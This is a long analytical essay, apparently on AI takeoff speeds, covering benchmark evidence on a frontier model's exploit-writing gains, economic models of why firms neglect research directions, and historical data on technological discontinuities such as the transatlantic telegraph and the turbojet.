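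Much of the difference between these tests probably comes from thresholds. A complete exploit needs many steps to work in sequence. If there are ten steps, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 60 to 97 percent, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.6 to 74 percent. Carlini and colleagues' test of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs fits this pattern. Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but it took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

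Combining many tests shows the size of the jump better. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, merged about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly of exploit-writing, into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This is good evidence of a real but moderate jump in exploit-writing.

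The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that several AI tools had already checked. Christiano's account predicts this, since people had been using AI to find flaws for some time and had already found the easy ones.

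*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures models by how long a human expert would need for the security tasks they can reliably complete. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not yet tell whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its test had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

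General ability, which Anthropic was targeting, also improved faster. Anthropic's index of many benchmarks rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the later period starts. The company credited specific, undisclosed advances by human researchers and warned that the new model's score was very uncertain. So exploit-writing may have followed general ability upwards, with thresholds making the rise look steeper. The case does not show an ignored measure jumping while the targeted ones stayed smooth.

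### When competition smooths an ignored measure

Competition can smooth a measure that no firm targets if the measure rises along with something firms do target. This works best when partial ability counts, as with minor crashes, and worst when only complete success counts.

Developers also have to release new versions often. Christiano expected the size of each visible step to depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release. Epoch AI noticed that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in security skills, while the version partners received in April was much stronger. If Anthropic had released the early version first, outsiders would have seen two smaller steps.

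If a skill comes from general improvements, rivals should get it when they make similar improvements. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. At that pace of imitation, a seven-month jump is valuable but short-lived.

Firms want useful AI but can train only on what they can specify and grade, so they may not be targeting quite what they think. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that developers might train on the most easily measured tasks that seem to need intelligence and hope the skills carry over. Abilities that are hard to grade would then be side effects, and could improve suddenly even though everyone wanted them. The essay also gives a reason to expect smoother progress in economic value. Unlike an animal, which dies if it has a large gap in its abilities, an AI system with large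 gaps can still be worth paying for, because people can fill in for whatever it does badly.

Competition to improve language models does little to smooth the arrival of a method that firms ignore. Better language models may also be better at writing exploits, but they do not make a different learning algorithm work better, except perhaps by helping the people who study it. The chips bought for language models could also run the ignored method, so buying more of them enlarges the overhang of computing power available to it. Competition would smooth the method's arrival only if someone ran it at ten times and then a hundred times its usual scale, where rivals could see the results, before anyone ran it at a thousand times.

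## Why competing firms neglect some research directions

A firm will pay to run an ignored method at ten and then a hundred times its usual scale only if it expects to profit. Economists have identified several reasons why a research direction can be worth more to society than to any firm that might pursue it. Most of their models are about drugs, cars or manufacturing, and their assumptions only partly fit AI.

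### Profits the incumbent already has

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to a newcomer. An incumbent, a firm already established in the technology, might make a profit of 100 now and 120 with a new method, so inventing the method gains it only 20. An entrant that took over the market with the same method would gain 120. If the research costs 50, the entrant will pay for it and the incumbent won't. Economists call this the replacement effect because the incumbent's new profit replaces its old one.

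A lab that sells language models therefore has less reason than a startup to develop a different method that does the same work slightly better. But the effect weakens as inventions become more valuable. If the new method would earn 1,000 and the lab already earns 100 from its current one, the lab gains 900 and the startup 1,000. Arrow proved that the newcomer's incentive is always larger, but that the ratio between the two incentives falls steadily as the invention improves. The replacement effect can explain why a frontier lab ignores a moderately better method, but not why it would ignore one that could dominate the industry.

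Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and he regarded a temporary lead that newcomers can challenge as closer to competition. The frontier labs have that kind of lead. If an incumbent expects somebody else to find the method, it has to consider the chance, q, of losing its whole market. Inventing the method first is then worth 20 + 100q to it, which is 30 at q = 0.1 and 100 at q = 0.8. An incumbent will therefore feel safest, and invest least, where nobody else seems to be working.

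The effect can reverse for new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that when a new product competes with an old one still on sale, a monopolist selling both can have more reason to innovate than a newcomer. A lab that could offer a new kind of AI alongside its language models may be in this situation.

### Knowledge that rivals can copy

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Research* (1959) that a firm captures only part of the value of basic research because the results are useful to many others. He stood by most of this in a later essay, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, but added that firms had managed to patent some basic results.

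Suppose a method costs 30 to discover and will bring the industry 100 in profit. If ten firms can use it immediately, the discoverer gets about 10, so no firm will pay for the research. A firm will pay for it if it can keep the method secret long enough to earn 40.

Selling the idea instead is difficult. Arrow pointed out that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it without paying. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing research, notes that even if no sale follows, a potential buyer can profit just from learning that a reputable seller thought the discovery worth offering.

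AI firms often benefit from their competitors' research. Google researchers published the Transformer, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI's o1. Firms will therefore probably underfund general ideas that competitors can learn from a paper, and prefer work whose results are hard to reproduce without a lot of money or private data.

### Racing to the quick project

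Competition can also push firms towards the wrong projects. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) showed that firms race to make easy inventions even when harder ones would be worth more. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) found that the problem gets worse as a field becomes more lucrative, because higher rewards attract more competitors.

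In one example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6, and inventing either one halves the value of the other. Starting with the vaccine gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and starting with the drug gives 6 + 5 = 11, so the vaccine should come first.

Now suppose that the drug is twice as easy to find as the vaccine, that nobody minds waiting, and that ten equal firms are all working on the vaccine. Each expects a tenth of 13, or 1.3. A firm that switches to the drug has two chances in eleven of finding it before anyone finds the vaccine. If it does, it collects 6 for the drug and expects a tenth of the vaccine's remaining 5. If it doesn't, it expects a tenth of the drug's remaining 3. On average it makes about 1.43, so it switches. A firm gains by switching only when there are at least four firms.

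To measure the effect, Bryan and colleagues studied which Covid-19 projects firms chose in the first half of 2020, mostly before large government subsidies. They estimated that 74 percent more firms would have worked on vaccines under the best allocation. Most of this gap arose because firms could not expect to capture the full value of a vaccine. When the model let them capture all of it, only 10.2 percent of the gap remained, so racing alone did fairly little harm.

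In AI, the quick project is the next improvement to language models, and the slow one might be a different learning algorithm. The model predicts that the recent boom has made the slow project less attractive, even to firms that consider it more valuable. This prediction depends on the two projects being substitutes. A new paradigm would earn less from office work if language models already did most of it, but it would keep most of its value if it could do things language models cannot.

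### Crowding into hot areas

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) found that too many researchers crowd into the most rewarding problems, even when inventors receive the full value of what they invent. Because nobody owns an unsolved problem, researchers can move to these problems without accounting for how much they reduce the expected rewards of those already working on them.

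Suppose two researchers each choose one of two problems, worth 30 and 15. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving the one they choose, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. If both choose the larger problem, the expected total is 15, or 7.5 each. If they split up, the total rises to about 16.9, but whoever takes the smaller problem expects only 5.6, so neither switches to it.

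Hopenhayn and Squintani call an area hot if it offers a high expected return per researcher, so an area can be hot because its problems are easy rather than important. In their rough calculation, the best allocation of researchers is worth at most about 20 percent more than the market's. They think the losses can be far larger when researchers move from problem to problem, because everyone in a crowded area has to start again when one of them succeeds.

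The model assumes that everyone knows what each problem is worth before starting. This is a poor description of AI, where people disagree about whether an unfamiliar method will work at all. If investors underestimate the method, it will attract even fewer people than the model predicts, but if they overestimate it, it will become the next hot area.

### Work that pays only after the world changes

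In *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012), the economist Samuel Kortum asked why we didn't already have better electric cars. The paper he was discussing, Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), offers an answer. An improvement to petrol engines earns money immediately, but an improvement to electric cars earns money only once people want them, and by then someone else will probably have improved on it.

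In Acemoglu's simplest model, which has two periods, a researcher divides her time between the technology in use and an alternative that may replace it in the second period. Before then, someone else may build on her work and take all the later profit, in which case society still benefits from her work but she does not. The table below applies his formulas to an invented case in which the alternative has a 50 percent chance of taking over, each improvement adds 20 percent to quality, and the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent.

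| Chance that someone else improves on the work first | Time the researcher gives the alternative | Time that would be best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 12.1% |

Faster progress makes the neglect worse. As others become more certain to improve on her work, the researcher abandons the alternative almost completely, although it would be better for society if she spent slightly more time on it.

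Acemoglu's argument fits AI well. A lab can sell an improved language model for a few months before a rival overtakes it, but may never have anything to sell if it improves a method nobody can use yet. However, Acemoglu assumed that later inventors pay nothing to the people whose work they build on. A lab can avoid some of this loss by keeping its early results secret or by hiring everyone who understands the method. Acemoglu also warned that the slow arrival of electric cars did not prove that the market had made a mistake, because nobody knew what extra research on them would have returned.

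### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. The economist Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 paper on competing technologies that early luck can decide which of them wins, even if another would have been better in the long run.

Suppose method A is worth 10 to its first user, and each new user gets 1 more for every earlier user. Method B is worth only 6 to its first user, but each new user gets 3 more for every earlier user. The first user picks A because 10 is more than 6, the second picks A because 11 is more than 6, and so on. The eleventh user gets 20 from A, but would have got 36 from B if the first ten had chosen it. Nobody wants to switch first, because B is still worth only 6 to its first user.

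An investor could break the lock-in by compensating B's early users. At the start this would have cost 5, with 4 going to the first user and 1 to the second, after which B is the better choice even without compensation. Once ten people have adopted A, it costs 40. Lock-in therefore makes it more expensive to try an alternative, but an investor who expects B to be worth thousands will still pay.

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1988) describes a real case. The US Navy developed light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, to power its submarines. These reactors had a reputation for being inferior to other designs, but they had a large head start when a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, and they came to dominate it.

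For AI methods, the earlier adopters are the people who write the software, train the engineers and design the chips. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than competing ideas. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had many of the basic ideas by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks did not become dominant until the 2010s, when people trained them on graphics chips developed largely for video games.

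Today's AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a Transformer does. A method that needs many small, irregular steps would run badly on them. It might need only a tenth as many operations as a language model, but run at 2 percent of the chips' top speed, compared with 40 percent for the language model. It would then take twice as long and look like a failure, even though it would easily beat the language model on a chip designed for it. No chipmaker will design that chip until someone has shown that the method works, which is hard to do without the chip.

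### Evidence from cancer trials

These models show how neglect could happen, but it is hard to check whether it does, because nobody can observe the research that firms didn't do. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found an unusually good way to deal with this problem by studying cancer drugs. Every type and stage of cancer is a possible target for drug research, so they could count how much work went into each. They could also predict how long the research would take, because regulators usually want evidence that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, and this takes much longer to collect when patients survive for many years anyway.

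"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?", a study of cancer drug trials, gives two possible reasons why firms neglect long projects. Firms may give less weight to future profits than society would. Patents may also discourage long trials, because they last 20 years from filing and drug firms usually file before trials begin. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, which would leave 17 years of protection, while a trial for early prostate cancer took 18, which would leave 2. A private company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the long one.

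Budish and colleagues compared the number of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, and about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which had a rate of about 70 percent. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

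This alone does not show that firms were at fault, because early cancers might be harder to treat or patients might want new drugs less. To check, the economists looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators accept blood counts and similar measures in place of survival for these cancers, so a trial can be short even if the patients live for years. Blood cancers had roughly twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, and blood cancers with better survival did not have fewer trials than those with worse survival. Among the deadliest cancers, for which trials are short anyway, blood cancers and other cancers had about the same number of trials. This is a good reason to think that trial length caused the difference, rather than blood cancers being easier to study.

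Even so, a sensible government would also prefer quick projects to slow ones, other things being equal, so the economists compared publicly and privately funded trials. For each 10-point increase in the survival rate, the number of public trials fell by 8.6 percent and the number of private ones by about 13 percent. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and essentially all of them were public. The register did not record a sponsor for about half of all trials, but this would bias the comparison only if the missing records were related to survival.

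The history of prevention drugs fits too. American regulators had approved six, and each either relied on an early measure of success, such as infection with the virus that causes cervical cancer, or came out of publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion, because trials were slow. The dollar estimate is very uncertain, ranging from $7 billion to $172 billion. Quicker trials would be valuable even if firms were perfectly patient, so the figure doesn't measure firms' mistakes.

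The study is strong evidence that private firms avoid slow research more than public funders do, at least in medicine. It does not separate the effect of impatience from the effect of the patent rules. AI firms rely much less on patents, so if the patent rules caused most of the avoidance, it should be weaker in AI.

The blood counts may be the most useful part of the comparison with cancer drugs. In AI, the equivalent is a small, cheap experiment that reliably predicts how a method will perform at full size. Such experiments are possible with language models because the models improve predictably with more data and computing power. A method whose small versions look useless is like a drug for early prostate cancer, because investors would have to pay for many years of work before learning whether it worked.

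Direct evidence about the range of AI research is thinner. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. Companies' research was less diverse than universities' and concentrated on deep-learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. This is what the models predict, but a field can also narrow because one approach is better. The study also came before ChatGPT and the enormous investment that followed.

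### Who pays for neglected work anyway

The replacement effect that holds back incumbents also gives newcomers an opportunity. In Clayton Christensen's history of disk drives, new firms repeatedly succeeded with products that the established firms' customers did not want. AI's newcomers include the neolabs, which have no language-model profits to protect.

Newcomers need investors, and venture capital suits unlikely projects. A fund that puts $10 million into each of 100 startups can lose everything on 99 of them and still triple its money if the other returns 300-fold. A big company could do the same with its own research, and Arrow thought that private enterprise's best protection against risk was large firms running many small projects. But venture funds usually promise to return their investors' money within about ten years, so they suit unlikely projects better than slow ones. They also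 follow fashions, as the dot-com bubble showed.

Public and charitable funders can wait longer. Arrow noted that universities, governments and private individuals did most basic research, and he thought this was necessary. Early on, nobody can be very confident which direction is best, so it makes sense to try many and drop the weak ones as evidence comes in. But in the cancer study, public funders also favoured quick trials, though less strongly than firms did. Bryan and colleagues also warn that a large non-profit working on the slow, valuable project may push profit-seeking firms further towards quick ones, because it adds a competitor.

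Acemoglu showed that people with unusual skills, tastes or beliefs partly correct the market's lack of variety, because they will work on an alternative that looks unprofitable to everyone else. Many of the academics who study the brain's learning algorithm are probably such people. They keep a research direction alive, but they can rarely get a data centre to pursue it.

Even if most firms ignore an idea, several people may have it at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is normal in science. He and a colleague examined 264 cases in which people made the same discovery independently. If he was right, a team working alone on a new AI method should expect others to find it too. But 179 of these cases had only two discoverers, and a list of repeated discoveries cannot include those that nobody made until decades after they became possible.

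Competing firms can easily duplicate some research while neglecting other directions. *Simultaneous Innovation and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski, 2017) traces both problems to poor coordination, since firms choose projects without knowing what others have chosen. If ten patient, sensible teams each pick one of ten equally good ideas at random, on average three or four ideas will have no team, while others will have two or three.

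### Where neglect should be worst

The pressures multiply when they fall on the same direction. Suppose a method would be worth 100 to society in ten years, and the firm that invents it can keep half of that. If the firm discounts the future at 15 percent a year when society would use 5 percent, the method's value to the firm relative to society falls by a further 60 percent, to about a fifth. If current chips run the method badly, the firm also has to pay for new ones. The most neglected AI research should therefore be slow to earn a return, easy to copy and unsuited to today's chips.

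Research that firms neglect may not be the most likely to produce a sudden and decisive advance. If firms neglect a method because rivals could copy it, rivals probably will copy it once it works, and the inventor's lead will be short. If they neglect it because it runs badly on existing chips, someone would have to design and manufacture new chips before anyone could scale it up, which takes years and is hard to hide. The exception is a method that needs very little computing power, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like algorithm.

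A slow return is different because it discourages investors without making the finished method less powerful or easier to copy. The industry should worry most about a direction that shows almost no results for years and then runs well on chips the labs already own. Such work would still need funding during those years, most likely from universities, governments and rich people who do not need a quick return.

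## How often technologies have jumped, and on which measures

Economic models can explain why firms might not pursue a good method, but not how often technologies leap ahead of their trends. The most thorough attempt to count such leaps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a small team expanded until 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building height, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and particle accelerator energy.

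### How the researchers measured a jump

The team compared each new record with the one before it, and worked out how long the old rate of progress would have taken to get there. In their own example, a technology stands at 600 units, has been improving by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 units five years later. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took only 5 years, so it came 95 years early:

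(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

For trends that grew by a percentage each year, the same calculation used compound growth. At 600 units, an annual gain of 2 units is a third of one percent. Compound growth at that rate takes about 86 years to reach 800, so the jump shrinks to 81 years.

A technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once has not jumped, because it is only back on trend.

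The team recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years large. Some large jumps look unimpressive. The Washington Monument of 1884 was only about 6 percent taller than any earlier structure, but it counted as a 106-year jump because record heights had grown so slowly since prehistory. So a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke away from an established trend. The researcher called those that did robust, and the Washington Monument was not among them.

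The size of a jump also depends on the trend the researchers fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says they treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and did not usually look for curves that fitted better. The Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858 about five times as heavy as any before it, was roughly 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially. But the team's comparison warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. Jumps were also about twice as common in trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others, so some of them may appear only because the fitted curve was wrong.

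### How many they found

The team found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 of those were also robust. The 14 occurred in 12 trends but came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

About a third of the trends had a large robust jump. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, then picked measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound.

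On average, each trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or one every thousand years. That figure is sensitive to how one treats the distant past. The team calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates. If one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 9,900 years, the average of their rates is 0.005 a year. Pooling the years instead gives one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year, which is fifty times lower. When the team pooled the years of all its trends, the rate was only about 0.0002 jumps a year. One trend, for the greatest altitude to which people had sent an object, starts in about 350,000 BC, so it adds a vast number of years for which nobody has any data.

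Recent history is a better guide to a modern industry. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that most jumps happened after 1800, though perhaps only because the records are better. The rate has not obviously risen since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused a robust jump of more than ten years, seven had happened by 1960.

The share of progress that comes from jumps may be a more useful measure. In the average trend, large robust jumps supplied 14 percent of all progress, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale. Christiano's rough guess for algorithms was 10 percent. Since the team looked for trends that had jumped, its higher figure gives little reason to think he was far wrong.

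### Features and performance

If competition smooths only what firms are trying to improve, jumps should be rarer on the measures closest to a product's purpose. The team sorted its measures into categories that partly test this. A feature is something good but far from the whole point, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, roughly captures the point of the activity. The team also separated products that people use from technical measurements, such as the brightness of a light source. The counts below include jumps that were not robust.

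| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of over 10 years | Trends with a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 product features and in none of the six performance measures. If the 11 trends with large jumps had been drawn at random from all 22, the chance that none would be a performance measure is about 0.6 percent.

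That calculation wrongly treats the trends as independent. Four of the 11 measure the height of buildings and other structures, three measure the speed of getting something across the Atlantic, and two measure the size of the same ship. Six performance measures is also a very small sample. Even if 39 percent of such measures had large jumps, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of six independent measures had one (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The comparison is some evidence that performance jumps less often than features do, but large jumps in performance could still be fairly common.

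Firms can also compete hard on a measure that the team counted as a feature. Shipping lines had been making the Atlantic crossing gradually faster for about eighty years, and they competed for the Blue Riband, a title held by the fastest regular liner. The team counted crossing speed as a feature, presumably because passengers also cared about comfort, safety and price. In 1919 the first non-stop flight, using a method that the shipping lines did not use, put crossing speed about 350 years ahead of the trend.

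The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic was a jump only for short messages. In 1858 it carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. For a 140-character message, it was more than 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend. But the cable transmitted so slowly that anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Telecommunications had no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 on a broader measure, the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers. Similarly, nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight but not clearly in explosive power per dollar.

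A forecast of a jump in AI is nearly meaningless unless the forecaster names the measure. A jump will probably appear on some narrow benchmark if someone checks enough of them, but it may never appear in a broad enough average. One critic of this whole approach asked whether progress in large ships had seemed gradual to Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs.

### Whether the jumps came from neglected routes

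The table below lists the ten events behind the large robust jumps. The last column gives the researchers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how fundamentally new each approach was.

| Event | Measure | Years early | New approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 1 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 | 5 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 1.5 |
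| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 | 1 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 230 | 1 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 | 4 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | 130 | 1 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 | 5 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 | 4 |
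| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | 2 |

Six of the ten score 2 or less. At least two of these happened mainly because someone spent a lot on a measure that others had good reason not to maximise. As far as Grace could tell, the Great Eastern was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. Its holds were never full, and it ran at a loss for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a tiny payload and terrible accuracy to get that range. Neither jump gave its owner a lasting advantage, and Christiano's argument allows for jumps like these.

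New approaches are more worrying. The project's 88 jumps came from 63 events, and only six of those events scored 4 or 5 for newness. Four of the six caused a large robust jump, compared with six of the other 57. This suggests that when a new approach causes a jump, the jump tends to be large. It does not show that most new approaches cause jumps, because the 63 events include only those that caused one.

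Aeroplanes caused a jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings because they became fast before they had the range to make the trip. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. But the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing was at least 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, and by the time they had the range they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. An unpowered projectile has to travel at several thousand miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first missile that could do it was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace thinks someone watching both trends could have predicted this jump.

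These methods can hardly be called neglected by the time they succeeded. Governments had just spent heavily on aeroplanes during the First World War, and a newspaper was offering a large prize for the crossing. Governments also paid for the missiles and for nuclear weapons. The telegraph is the best example of underfunding among the ten. After the first cable failed within about a month, laying a working replacement took eight years, mostly for lack of support. Cyrus Field, a businessman who led all five attempts, kept raising money and put in a lot of his own.

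The researchers' ratings of effort do not show whether the methods that produced these jumps were neglected. They rated effort only for the Atlantic trends. They gave 4 out of 5 for short messages at the time of the two cables, and 3 for both the first non-stop flight and the missile, so these measures were not neglected. But the ratings describe how hard people were trying to improve the measure by any means, and nobody rated how much work had gone into the method that produced the jump. Grace listed as an open question whether jumps are rarer where people put more effort into a measure.

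There is also no good data on how much warning people had of these jumps. The researchers planned to guess how many years ahead major governments had foreseen each one, but they left this blank. They did rate how anticipated the jumps were, but those ratings seem to be about whether they, or whoever suggested the case, had expected to find a jump there.

Other people's research may provide some warning of a jump. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, noticed that lesser-known advances often come before the famous ones. Before the laser, for example, researchers on the American atomic bomb project had developed explosive flashes far brighter than any searchlight. A jump can also be a warning of faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with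 a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warned that this was a quick observation, but if it holds up, a company that was surprised once by a new method should expect to fall further behind.

### An estimate from 50 technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also helped AI Impacts find cases, tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list not compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, read quickly about each one, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had plausibly jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big (24 percent of the technologies), including those in printing, aluminium and radar. His full table is in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting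 and gradualism*.

These are one person's impressions, and Sempere admitted that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. He guessed that only a third of his big jumps would pass the stricter test for a large robust jump. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded up to 10. A researcher from AI Impacts found some support for this guess. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies Sempere thought might have jumped, and found large robust jumps in three.

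To get a yearly rate, Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's start if that was later. The first big jump took 88 years on average, which suggests a chance of roughly 1 percent per year for a technology that jumps at some point. If only a tenth of technologies ever jump, the chance for one picked at random is roughly 0.1 percent per year. This matches AI Impacts' rate, but the agreement is partly luck, because AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to jump, which raises its rate, and included thousands of quiet years, which lower it.

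For AI, Sempere adjusted his figures to a 30 percent chance of ever having a large robust jump and, if it does, a 2 percent chance per year, which multiply to about 0.6 percent per year. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way. One of his reasons for it was that the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump, which other commenters disputed.

Several of Sempere's cases are doubtful. He counted the type of transistor that made modern chips possible as a possible big jump, but it was slower and less reliable at first, and computing per dollar kept growing at about the same rate. He initially explained Gutenberg's press as an easy application of Chinese printing to a simpler alphabet. After a commenter replied that European printers had almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, Sempere conceded that his explanation was probably wrong.

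Printing may still be a good example of neglect by a large industry. One commenter estimated that copying manuscripts took about 25,000 person-years of work annually when the press arrived, and presumed that very little effort went into finding a better method.

The same commenter accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance that a field has a big jump at some time in its history, but put the chance of one just as AI reaches human level below 5 percent. The commenter reasoned that a jump could come decades too early or too late to matter, and that the many people already working on AI have probably found most of the easy gains. The first reason is sound, but the second is less convincing for a method that few of those people have tried.

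Sempere's list also includes inventions that did something for the first time, such as powered flight and a technique for copying DNA. AI Impacts' method cannot handle these, because a measure that starts at zero has no earlier trend to compare against. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explicitly leaves them out of its base rate. The historical rate would therefore be a poor guide to how surprising it would be if a new kind of AI could do something that no earlier system could.

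### Evidence from competitive markets

The biggest weakness of the AI Impacts data is that little of it comes from industries where many companies competed. Pharaohs building pyramids and armies at war, for example, did not face commercial competition. Neither of the project's two AI trends, in image recognition and chess, had a jump of more than ten years, but two trends are too few to show much.

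*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005), a marketing study of more ordinary products, followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that their performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply. This counts against the idea that competition makes every technology improve steadily, but a sharp rise is not necessarily a jump above the long-run trend. For example, a product that improves by 61 percent every five years, and not at all in between, keeps pace with steady growth of 10 percent a year.

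The most relevant finding comes from *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), which fitted a model of steps and waits to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in total. As the number of competitors rose, performance improved in smaller steps, which Christiano would expect. But the waits between steps also grew longer, which is harder to reconcile with firms taking every profitable step as soon as they can. Competition may not have caused either change, since a market could attract more companies as its technology matures and the easy improvements run out.

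Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with long average waits between improvements continued to improve in large steps. A few years without visible progress are therefore weak evidence that a rival method cannot improve further.

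## Neglected technologies outside AI that later proved decisive

Case histories show how much work had gone into a method before it produced a jump, which counts of past jumps do not. Five are useful for thinking about AI: the turbojet, the fission bomb, xerography, messenger RNA vaccines and small disk drives. In each case it matters who passed the method over and why, who paid for it, how long it took to get from a first demonstration to success, whether it jumped ahead on something users valued, and whether an informed observer could have predicted it.

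All five technologies are famous because they worked. Two well-funded rivals to the silicon chip failed, which makes them a useful check on lessons drawn from the successes.

### The turbojet

In 1929 Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, thought of using a turbine to propel an aeroplane with a jet of hot gas instead of a propeller. The Air Ministry turned him down because no existing material could stand the heat and stress. In *Frank Whittle*, Coar (2002) suspected that officials expected better materials fairly soon because they were already paying one of their own scientists, A. A. Griffith, to develop a turbine that would drive a propeller. Whittle approached four companies without success, and in 1935 he let his patent lapse to save the renewal fee.

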